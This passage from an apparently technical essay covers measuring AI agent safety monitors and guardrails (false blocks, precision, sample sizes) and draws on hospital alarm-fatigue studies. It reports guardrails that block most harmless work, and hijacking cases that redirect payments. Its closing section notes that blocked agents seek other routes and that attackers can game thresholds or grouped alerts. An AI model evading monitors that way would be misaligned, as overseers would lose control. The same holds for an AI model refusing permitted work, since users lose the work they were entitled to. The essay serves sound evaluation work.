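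The 8% is the estimated share of chatbot queries that are malicious, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The base rate for an agent's actions is probably much lower, which would reduce the precision of even the better monitors. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning, missed 26.8% of unethical runs and had a precision of 89.2%, which implies that it flagged about 0.8% of the ethical ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be about 9%.

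### The mix of harmless cases

Reweighting assumes that the harmless cases in the test are as difficult as those in real use. AgentDrift contains ordinary harmless sessions and "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard ones. Its false-flag rate therefore depends on the proportions in which the evaluator mixes them:

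$$f = w_{\text{ordinary}}\,f_{\text{ordinary}} + w_{\text{hard}}\,f_{\text{hard}}$$

| Harmless sessions in the test | False-flag rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard, as in the test set | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The precision varies threefold while the detector and the base rate stay the same. Replacing all the ordinary sessions with hard ones lowers it as much as cutting the base rate from 2% to about 0.6% would. A published precision is therefore of little use without the base rate and a description of the harmless cases. If the evaluator reports a separate false-block rate for each kind of harmless action, an operator can estimate the proportion of each kind from its own logs and calculate its expected false-block rate.

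Difficult harmless cases also have to resemble the dangerous ones in style, or a detector can separate them by style alone. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on AgentDrift, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999 without flagging any of the 825 harmless sessions. It had learned how the sessions were written, because the language model that generated the data used a different template for each category. For example, the string "2026" appeared in 74.2% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but only 4.6% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark of recorded agent runs, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.520, about the same as guessing.

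### Auditing the alarms

Checking the alarms a monitor raises in daily use is a direct way to measure its precision. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, checked 510 alarms from three monitors on two benchmarks and found that 239 concerned safe runs. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the four combinations of monitor and benchmark they tested. It would normally be higher in deployment, where unsafe runs are rarer than in benchmarks.

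Checking every alarm by hand is slow, so they developed a method for ranking alarms so that the most likely false ones are checked first. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on known examples of one class and a set of unlabelled cases. The known examples were 40 verified safe runs for each combination, and the unlabelled cases were alarms. The monitor had accepted all of the known safe runs, whereas a false alarm is a safe run that it rejected, so the known examples may look quite unlike the false alarms the model has to find. To compensate, the method shifts the known safe runs towards the boundary at which the monitor raises an alarm. It also pushes the model less strongly to rank plausible false alarms below the known safe runs.

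A reviewer with time to check only 5% of the alarms, or 27, would find 22.67 false ones by following this queue (an average over three training runs). The reviewer would find 17.00 with the best earlier method, about 13 by picking alarms at random, and 12 by following the monitors' own risk scores, so those scores did not help. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, the first 5% of the queue contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for the earlier method.

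Estimating a monitor's precision requires a random sample of alarms, not the front of such a queue, where the method deliberately puts false alarms. Estimating its miss rate requires a sample of the actions it allowed. The queue is better used as a source of difficult harmless cases for future tests. Even then, comparing the old monitor with its replacement on these cases can be misleading. They were collected because the old monitor got every one of them wrong, so almost any replacement will look like an improvement.

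### Authorisation pairs

An evaluator can use matched pairs to test whether an overseer considers what the user authorised as well as how alarming an action looks. The two cases in a pair are as similar as possible, except that the user authorised the action in only one. For example, both cases could involve the force-push described earlier, with one user who asked for it and one who asked only for a clean-up.

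A strict score counts a pair as correct only if the overseer allows the authorised action and blocks the unauthorised one. An overseer that blocks everything or allows everything scores 0, and one that blocks at random gets at most 25% of pairs right on average. An overseer that reacts only to the wording of the command also scores 0 on the force-push pair, because it gives both cases the same answer.

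Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, used matched cases to examine guardrails that estimate how much a proposed action depends on the user's request and how much on outside text. One way to do this is to remove each source in turn and check how much less likely the action becomes. If the outside text has more influence, the action looks more like an attack. This can be misleading because agents often need outside information to do what the user asked. For example, an agent asked to send money to Alice may have to look up her account number with a banking tool.

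The experiment had 24 base cases and two kinds of comparison. In one, the action stayed the same and remained authorised, and only the source of a required value changed, so that Alice's account number came from the tool instead of the user. In the other, the action changed and became unauthorised, such as sending the money to Mallory. Two language models, Llama and Gemma, were used to produce the influence scores.

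Moving the account number to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 points for Llama and 1.01 for Gemma. The unauthorised action looked worse than the authorised one by only 0.53 points for Llama and 0.46 for Gemma. The signal contains some information about authorisation, but on average it reacts about twice as strongly to a harmless lookup.

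No threshold could fix this. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged no authorised actions, the Llama version missed 75.0% of unauthorised actions and the Gemma version missed 62.5%. At a threshold of zero, the Llama version caught 75.0% of unauthorised actions but also flagged 62.5% of authorised ones. A test that compared ordinary harmless tasks with obvious attacks could easily have hidden the problem, because the outside influence, the action and the authorisation would all have changed together.

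The same pairs exposed a different weakness in AgentWatcher, a monitor that uses a language model to reason about the influential text. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher did fairly well, flagging 21 of the 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of the 24 authorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, AgentWatcher flagged all 48, so it acted as a block-all overseer in the situation where an attacker is trying to interfere. Measured by hit rate alone, it would have appeared to improve from 87.5% to 100%.

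AttriGuard, a third design, compares each proposed call with a reference call and approves exact matches automatically. Most other calls go to a closer review, which blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of unauthorised calls matched the reference and skipped the review, compared with 29.2% of authorised calls. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of unauthorised calls and 47.1% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator who tested only the review step would have overestimated the whole system.

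These cases were built to be difficult, so the percentages don't predict error rates in ordinary use. The percentages are also rough because there are only 24 base cases. They are better evidence of what a monitor responds to than of how often it will be wrong.

### False blocks on different workloads

A monitor's false-block rate can vary greatly between kinds of work, even without deliberately difficult cases. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt from Meta that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it flagged similar shares of hijacked sessions on two benchmarks, 88.3% on AgentDojo and 87.4% on AgentDrift. But it also flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 32% of its flags would be correct on AgentDojo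 and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

A threshold that keeps false blocks within a limit on one workload may therefore let them exceed it on another. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a detector called BlindGuard with the aim of blocking 5% of harmless traffic. It blocked 12% to 30% on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as mathematics and science questions. BlindGuard scores each agent relative to the others in the same conversation, and a threshold on that relative scale did not carry over to new conversations. Language models acting as judges blocked 17% to 54% of the harmless traffic, which lowered the guarded system's accuracy by up to 24.4 percentage points.

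False block rates also depend on the model. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer. The test includes 49 harmless, useful actions from ordinary tasks, so every error on them is a false block. Gemini 3 Pro Preview blocked none of them, GPT-5.1 blocked 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 27%. A monitor that blocked a quarter of ordinary actions would be too disruptive for daily use, however many dangerous actions it caught.

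### From single verdicts to finished tasks

A guardrail that judges single actions well doesn't guarantee that an agent's work will be safe or useful. In OSGuard, people labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best guardrail, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% of them correctly. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then used that model to guard an agent on 45 full tasks with a hidden trap. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser, and the agent should do so without deleting the other history.

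| | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | not applicable | 4.4% |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. Its overall accuracy of 79.9% came largely from easier actions. It was right on only 50.0% of actions from tasks with traps like these.

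Whole-task results are just as important for harmless work. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on a simulated household robot that plans its actions with GPT-4o. They gave it 300 safe tasks, as well as dangerous instructions disguised by five kinds of attack. The table below shows results for four of the guardrails. For Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, it shows the versions that check the text of the robot's plan.

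| Guardrail | Attacks intercepted | Safe instructions intercepted | Attacks that caused harm | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 19.5% | 3.4% | 35.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 55.6% | 21.7% | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard | 62.0% | 31.1% | 19.6% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 92.8% | 91.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, and Wang and colleagues call it the strongest defence. But it blocked safe instructions almost as often as attacks, so its balanced accuracy is 0.51 and its d′ is about 0.1. This is little better than blocking nine in ten instructions at random. With RoboSafe, a robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail.

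Without the unguarded figure, someone who saw that the robot completed 63.8% of its safe tasks under AgentSpec might blame the guardrail for the other 36.2%. Nearly all of those tasks would have failed without it too.

Task completion, unlike a verdict alone, also shows what happens after a block. Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on 14 live tasks, and in some runs outside text contradicted the user. In those runs AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and the agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of those cases. AttriGuard also blocked nine authorised proposals, and the user lost the intended result in all nine.

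Checking more steps can reduce task completion with little gain in safety. In one experiment by Yu and colleagues, agents completed 72.5% of their tasks when a guard checked only the final answer. When the guard also checked every tool call, the extra interventions mostly disrupted harmless work. Completion fell to 66.4%, while the safety score rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

### How many harmless actions a test needs

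Gemini's perfect result on the 49 ordinary actions in OSGuard is weaker evidence than it looks. If a monitor's true false-block rate is $p$, the chance that it makes no false blocks in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

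After $n$ trials without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). If a monitor blocks none of 50 harmless actions, an evaluator can therefore conclude only that its false-block rate is probably below 6%. A monitor that blocks 5% of harmless actions would make no errors on such a test about 8% of the time, and one that blocks 0.4% would make none 82% of the time.

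OSGuard reports Gemini's F1 on those 49 actions as 1.00 ± 0.00. It calculates the margin by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test results and seeing how much the score varies. If the results contain no errors, neither do the samples, so the margin is zero however small the test is. Abbasi and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting an upper limit of 0.4% on the false-flag rate of the text classifier that flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision could still be as low as 16% if the false-flag rate were at that limit.

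Readers therefore can't judge a claim of zero false positives without knowing the number of harmless trials. Fokou (2026) reports in the abstract of *PARALLAX* that a security system for agents blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with "zero false positives". The 280 attacks help estimate the hit rate but not the false-block rate. The upper limit on the false-block rate would be 6% if the zero came from 50 harmless actions and 0.1% if it came from 3,000.

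Telling a false-block rate of 0.1% from one of 0.4% takes thousands of harmless actions. The difference is worth the effort, since at a base rate of 0.1% and a hit rate of 90% it separates a precision of 47% from one of 18%. Requiring a clean result is a poor way to do it. A monitor with a true rate of 0.1% would get through 3,000 harmless actions without an error only 5% of the time. It is better to allow a few errors. With 2,000 harmless actions, an evaluator could accept a monitor that makes at most three false blocks:

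| True false-block rate | Expected false blocks in 2,000 | Chance of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 86% |
| 0.4% | 8 | 4% |

Comparing two monitors takes more harmless actions than measuring one, because both false-block rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from a rate of 0.4% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 4,300 harmless actions for each monitor. Fewer are enough if both monitors review the same actions and tend to make the same mistakes.

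The test can include far fewer dangerous actions than harmless ones. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 dangerous actions, its true hit rate probably lies between 79% and 96%. With a false-block rate of 0.4% and a base rate of 0.1%, the precision then lies between 16% and 19%. Fifty cases are therefore enough to estimate precision but not the miss rate, which could be anywhere from 4% to 21%. An operator who worries mainly about misses needs more dangerous cases and usually has to construct them, because finding a hundred at that base rate would take 100,000 real actions.

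All these numbers assume independent trials. Fifty pushes to the same repository in one session are closer to a single trial, since a monitor that misinterprets the repository will probably get all of them wrong. Ahad and colleagues derived 96 test conditions from 24 base cases but calculated their uncertainty from the 24 base cases. Labelling errors also matter at rates this low. If one in a thousand actions labelled harmless is actually dangerous, a monitor that correctly blocks those actions can have its measured false-block rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

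A large random sample can still contain too few difficult actions. Suppose 2% of an agent's harmless actions are difficult, such as authorised deletions, and a monitor blocks 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-block rate is

$$0.02 \times 20\% + 0.98 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.5\%$$

and four fifths of its false blocks come from the difficult actions. A random sample of 1,000 harmless actions would contain only about 20 of them. The evaluator can learn more by testing several hundred difficult actions separately and then weighting the two rates by how often each kind of action occurs in the operator's logs. A few hundred are enough because the rate among difficult actions is high, so the evaluator has to distinguish 20% from 10%, not 0.4% from 0.1%.

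## What hospitals learned from tuning alarms

Intensive-care units have dealt with rare dangers and frequent false alarms for decades. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the rhythm looks abnormal. Hospitals that tried to reduce alarms have often succeeded, but they have seldom checked whether the quieter monitors missed more emergencies.

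### Monitors set to miss nothing

Arrhythmia alarms warn of an abnormal heart rhythm. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* that designers deliberately made these alarms responsive enough to miss no life-threatening event, and accepted more false alarms in return. In signal detection theory, the monitors have a very low criterion. The number of alarms causes trouble, although the choice is easy to defend for any single alarm. A false alarm sends a nurse on a short walk, while a patient whose heart has stopped may die if no alarm sounds.

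For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive-care units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

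Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false, so the monitors had a precision of about 11%. Drew and colleagues call the 88.8% a false positive rate, but it is a share of alarms, so it isn't the medical counterpart of the false-block rate. The study doesn't give a hit rate, because the nurses reviewed only moments when an alarm had gone off.

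One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven electrical views the monitor recorded, so the monitor missed beats and sounded alarms for a slow or stopped heart. The seventh view was clear enough to count the beats. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

A correct alarm can also be useless. About a third of the alarms the nurses checked were for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which, according to guidelines, needs no drug treatment even when it is real. The manufacturer's default for this rhythm was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to a sound. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, set off 168 true alarms, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 of the 168 lasted 30 seconds,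 the point at which the guidelines recommend treatment, but those 12 occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

### How staff respond to unreliable alarms

In 2010 a patient died at an American hospital after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on duty remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Staff experience alarm fatigue when they hear so many false or irrelevant alarms that they stop noticing them or take longer to react.

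Laboratory experiments suggest that people adjust their responses to an alarm's reliability. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be real. If one alarm in five was real, they responded to about one in five. The rest responded to either all of the alarms or none.

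This habit can undo the benefit of a high hit rate. If staff can't tell true alarms from false ones, then

$$\text{share of emergencies attended} = \text{hit rate} \times \text{share of alarms answered}$$

Suppose one monitor detects 99% of emergencies with a precision of 10%, and another detects 90% with a precision of 50%. If staff respond to a share of alarms equal to each monitor's precision, they would attend 9.9% of emergencies with the first monitor and 45% with the second. Real nurses should do better, because they can often judge an alarm from the screen or from what they know about the patient.

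Matching is also a poor way to minimize expected loss. If one alarm in ten is real and staff can't tell which, they should answer every alarm when a missed emergency is more than nine times as bad as a wasted trip, and none when it is less. Answering one in ten is never the best choice, so the few subjects who answered every alarm or none at least used the right kind of strategy.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital. They classified each alarm by whether it was valid (the reading was correct) and actionable (it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation). In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about a patient's condition were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 1.0% were actionable.

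They then measured how long a nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was already there. The table groups these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
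|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

A statistical model fitted to the same data gave typical response times of 2.8, 5.3 and 8.5 minutes in intensive care, and 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes on the ward. Response times on the ward were less regular than these estimates suggest. After 80 or more useless alarms, ward nurses answered half of alarms about as quickly as before, but left a quarter for almost an hour.

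Alarm fatigue would explain these delays, but other things might too. The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how sick the patients were, and the busiest groups contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. A nurse who has just examined a restless child may also have good reason to ignore the next few alarms.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a smaller effect in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and the time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and the time rose by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour. Confirming an alarm is different from going to the patient, so the two studies don't directly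 contradict each other, but the Swedish results make it hard to assume that more alarms always cause long delays.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and counted 27 ways of measuring it, 16 of them questionnaires or scales. The review links alarm fatigue to delayed responses, stress and burnout, but it did not assess the quality of the studies. Staff plausibly respond more slowly when most alarms are useless, and some evidence supports this, but how much more slowly is uncertain.

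### Wider limits and short delays

Two simple ways to reduce alarms are to widen the limits that trigger them and to delay them by a few seconds. Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, estimated what both would do in the operating rooms of a women's hospital in Helsinki. Without changing any monitors, they took four weeks of alarms from 562 patients and counted how many a wider limit or an extra ten-second delay could have prevented.

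| Alarm | Old and new limit | Removed by new limit | Removed by delay | Removed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 90% → 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low blood pressure | 80 → 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heart rate | 40 → 35 beats a minute | 82% | 55% | 97% |

(The paper's discussion gives 8% instead of 82% for the new heart-rate limit, probably a misprint, since 8% and 55% could not add up to 97%.)

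Jämsä and colleagues call these figures hypothetical maximums. A patient whose oxygen had fallen to 89% when the alarm sounded might have kept falling to 85%, and then the wider limit would only have postponed the alarm. They had no data on which alarms mattered, so they couldn't estimate how many emergencies the new settings would miss or delay. They also cite a survey in which anaesthesiologists considered 88%, 86 mmHg and 48 beats a minute reasonable limits. The anaesthesiologists agreed with the new oxygen limit, but they wanted blood pressure and heart rate alarms to sound earlier than they already did.

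The argument for delaying alarms is that most of them are short. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). But a short alarm isn't necessarily false. Drew and colleagues examined 6,196 alarms for changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical signal that can reveal a poor blood supply. They regard 91% of these alarms as a nuisance because they lasted no more than a minute, and doctors diagnose the condition only if the change lasts at least a minute. However, the monitors sounded at a change of 2 millimetres on the chart, while the diagnosis requires only 1. A brief peak above 2 millimetres could therefore be part of a longer change that did meet the definition, and a one-minute delay would have silenced that alarm too.

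Delays may also prevent fewer alarms in practice than calculations suggest. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes changes to 17 monitor settings in a 20-bed intensive-care unit for transplant and heart patients. One of the changes averaged blood oxygen over ten seconds before an alarm could sound. The rate of oxygen alarms barely changed, going from 9.64 per patient per day to 9.95. The patients before and after the change were different people, so the averaging may have prevented some alarms, but clearly nowhere near the 42% reduction that Jämsä and colleagues later calculated for their unit.

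### Switching alarms off

The largest reductions came from silencing whole categories of alarm. Boston Medical Center started with a heart unit whose 28 monitored patients set off 87,870 audible alarms a week, or about 450 per patient per day. A task force from several professions decided which alarms were clinically significant, silenced the others, standardised the default settings and required staff to respond to every significant alarm. America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014) reports that audible alarms fell by 89%. The share of nurses who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%.

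Nobody filed an incident report involving a cardiac alarm after the settings changed. This is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because somebody has to notice a missed emergency before reporting it. Emergencies that would test the new settings are also rare. Only six of the 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco had life-threatening ventricular tachycardia in a month, so a 28-patient unit might go a long time without one.

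Sowan and colleagues switched off ten types of alarm, including most of those for premature heartbeats. As a safeguard, they lowered the number of premature beats per minute that would set off the one remaining alarm of that kind. Nurses also received training on the monitors. In the following ten weeks, alarms fell from 87.86 to 59.18 per patient per day, or by 33%. (The paper gives 24%, which compares the raw totals although the second period had more patient-days.)

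More than nine tenths of this fall came from the alarm types that the team had switched off, so it doesn't show that the remaining alarms were any more reliable. The nurses noticed little improvement. Of the 24 who completed the survey both before and after, no more than six changed their view on any item, and half still wanted more training. Sowan and colleagues didn't measure missed events.

The alarm count can fall almost to zero this way. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments* (Fernandes, Miles and colleagues, 2019) tested a program that groups repeated alarms and sends staff at most one notification of each type for each patient within a set period. On recordings from operations under anaesthesia, it reduced 586 alarms to four notifications, a cut of 99.3%. The program may well have removed mostly duplicates, but a program that sent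 no notifications would have scored 100% on the same measure, just as a monitor that blocks every action would have a perfect hit rate.

### Limits fitted to the patient

An alarm limit that suits most patients can be badly wrong for one. In the San Francisco study, a patient with a permanently irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's limit of 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the alarm for irregular rhythm into a silent message.

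Staff seldom make such adjustments. In the Helsinki operating rooms, only 1.9% of alarms about the patient's condition came from a limit that someone had changed from the default. In San Francisco, staff had switched on the pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, although the manufacturer requires it for all of them.

*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) evaluated software that prompts nurses to adjust alarm limits. If a nurse silences the same alarm for the fifth time in 30 minutes, or if the reading has been outside its limit for more than 20% of that time, a window opens on the monitor with an option to change the limit. The nurse can close it without changing anything. The trial compared two months before installation with two months after in a 56-bed intensive-care unit. Philips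 makes the software, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

Alarms that the software covers fell by 4.7%. Heart-rate alarms fell by 9.3%, breathing alarms by 11.8% and arterial-pressure alarms by 15.9%, but blood-oxygen alarms stayed the same. The unit had lowered its oxygen limit to 88% and lengthened the delay two years earlier, so nurses may have had little room to relax these settings further. Patients in the second period were also slightly less conscious on average, and sicker patients may have set off more alarms.

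This trial included a more careful check for harm than the others. Ruppel and colleagues reviewed deaths and resuscitations for any link to alarm management and found none. With 659 patients after the change, the rule of three gives an upper limit for such events of about one patient in 220. That limit is too high to rule out a serious problem, but it is more informative than an absence of complaints. The review would also miss patients who were treated late but recovered.

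### A score that counts suppressed true alarms

A public competition in 2015 scored programs on both errors. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening rhythms from four hospitals and had experts label each one true or false. Competitors wrote programs to decide whether to keep or suppress each alarm. The organisers released 750 alarms for training and kept 500 hidden for testing. According to the challenge's official page, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015), they took no more than three alarms of each type from any patient, so no single patient could dominate the results as one did in San Francisco.

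The score is

$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{T_{\text{kept}} + F_{\text{suppressed}}}{T_{\text{kept}} + F_{\text{suppressed}} + F_{\text{kept}} + 5\,T_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

where $T$ stands for true alarms and $F$ for false ones. Without the 5, this would be plain accuracy. The hidden test contained 157 true alarms and 343 false ones. A system that keeps every alarm gets all 157 true alarms right and all 343 false ones wrong, so it scores 100 × 157/500 = 31.4. A system that suppresses every alarm gets the 343 false ones right, but each of the 157 true ones counts five times in the denominator, so it scores 100 × 343/(343 + 785) = 30.4.

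| System | True alarms kept | False alarms suppressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every alarm | 100% | 0% | 31.4 |
| Suppress every alarm | 0% | 100% | 30.4 |
| Suppress half at random | 50% | 50% | 30.7 |
| Winning entry, real-time event | 92% | 88% | 81.4 |

On this test, any system that ignores the evidence scores about 31, whether it keeps or suppresses alarms, so the winner's 81.4 reflects an ability to tell true alarms from false ones. Zhou and colleagues later used a neural network to beat every real-time entry.

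The 5 overstates how heavily the score penalizes suppressing a true alarm relative to keeping a false one. If $S$ is the current score as a fraction, suppressing one more true alarm lowers it about $1 + 4S$ times as much as keeping one more false alarm. That ratio is about 2.3 for a system near the baselines, 4.3 for the winner, and close to 5 only when the score is almost perfect.

The near tie between the two baselines also depends on the share of true alarms, which was 31% in the test. If only 11% were true, as in the San Francisco sample, keeping every alarm would score 11 and suppressing every alarm would score 62. A hospital that used this score on its own alarms could conclude that it should switch off its monitors. Yet keeping every alarm in that sample would do less expected harm than suppressing them all if a missed emergency is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.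 Most doctors would surely consider a missed cardiac arrest far worse than that, so a weight of five on missed emergencies is too low when true alarms are this rare.

A second event gave the programs another 30 seconds of data after each alarm. The entry with the best score kept 99% of true alarms and suppressed 80% of false ones. That team had suppressed 6% of true alarms in real time, and the extra data brought this down to 1%. The real-time winner went from 8% to 5%. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* gives the improvement as 8% to 1%, which mixes the two teams' figures. The extra time helped both teams, though half of the records in the real-time event were not part of the second one. Clifford and colleagues suggest reconsidering the industry's standard for how late an alarm may sound, which would have to change before a hospital could wait this long.

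A later PhysioNet challenge, on sepsis, included timing in the score. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* explains that programs gained points for early warnings and lost them for late or missed warnings and for warnings about patients who never developed sepsis. Hospitals can change the point values to fit their priorities.

The 2015 challenge measured both kinds of suppression error only on alarms that had already sounded. Emergencies that the original monitor missed were not in the data, so a program that kept 99% of true alarms may have caught less than 99% of all emergencies.

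### Auditing mammogram readers

Breast-cancer screening handles this blind spot better. A radiologist reads mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, and decides which women to call back for further tests. Nearly all the women are healthy. Screening programmes audit readers on both the share of women they call back and the number of cancers they find per thousand women screened. Radiologists call the first figure the recall rate, which is different from recall in machine learning. Auditors would see from this figure if a reader called everyone back.

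Suppose two readers each examine the mammograms of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The first calls back 700 women and finds 50 cancers. The second calls back 1,400 and finds 52. The second reader finds two more cancers but also calls back 698 more healthy women, or 349 for each additional cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to call back a healthy woman.

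Auditors can also look for cancers that a reader missed by re-examining the mammograms of women who received a clear result but were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Some of these cancers will have grown since the mammogram, but others will have been visible on it. An alarm project could similarly look for missed events in the recordings of patients whose monitors stayed silent.

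### What carries over to agent monitors

The hospital findings apply most directly to alerts that a person has to answer, such as an action that a monitor escalates or a session it flags for review. For these alerts, the monitor's hit rate is only an upper limit on the share of dangers that people will deal with, so an operator also needs to know how many alerts people answer, how long they take, and what they decide.

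Operators can also trace alarms to their sources, as hospitals did. A single repository or command may cause a large share of false blocks, just as one patient with a weak signal caused nearly half of the arrhythmia alarms in San Francisco. Correcting the monitor's information about that source is safer than raising the threshold for every action. The default settings need particular care because developers will probably adjust them about as rarely as nurses adjust alarm defaults.

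A fall in the number of blocks needs the same scrutiny as a fall in alarms. After each change to the monitor's settings, the operator can label a random sample of the actions that the old settings would have blocked and the new ones allow. The operator can also run a fixed set of dangerous actions through the monitor in a sandbox. Hospitals can't stage cardiac arrests to test their alarms, so agent operators have less excuse than hospitals do for not measuring misses.

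Other lessons don't carry over to AI monitors, because patients don't adapt to the alarm. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% doesn't cause more patients to settle at 89%, so Jämsä and colleagues could make a rough estimate from old recordings. An agent that is blocked often looks for another route, and an attacker who learns the threshold can design an action to stay below it. Replaying old logs with a new threshold therefore gives only a first estimate of what the monitor will miss. Grouping repeated alarms carries a similar risk. If a monitor sends only one notification of each type per hour, an attacker could trigger it with a harmless action and then attack before the hour is up.

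A patient's blood oxygen often recovers within seconds, so a hospital monitor can wait briefly to see whether the problem goes away. A deletion command won't become safer in ten seconds, so holding it back helps only if an action monitor uses the time to gather evidence, for example by checking whether a backup exists.

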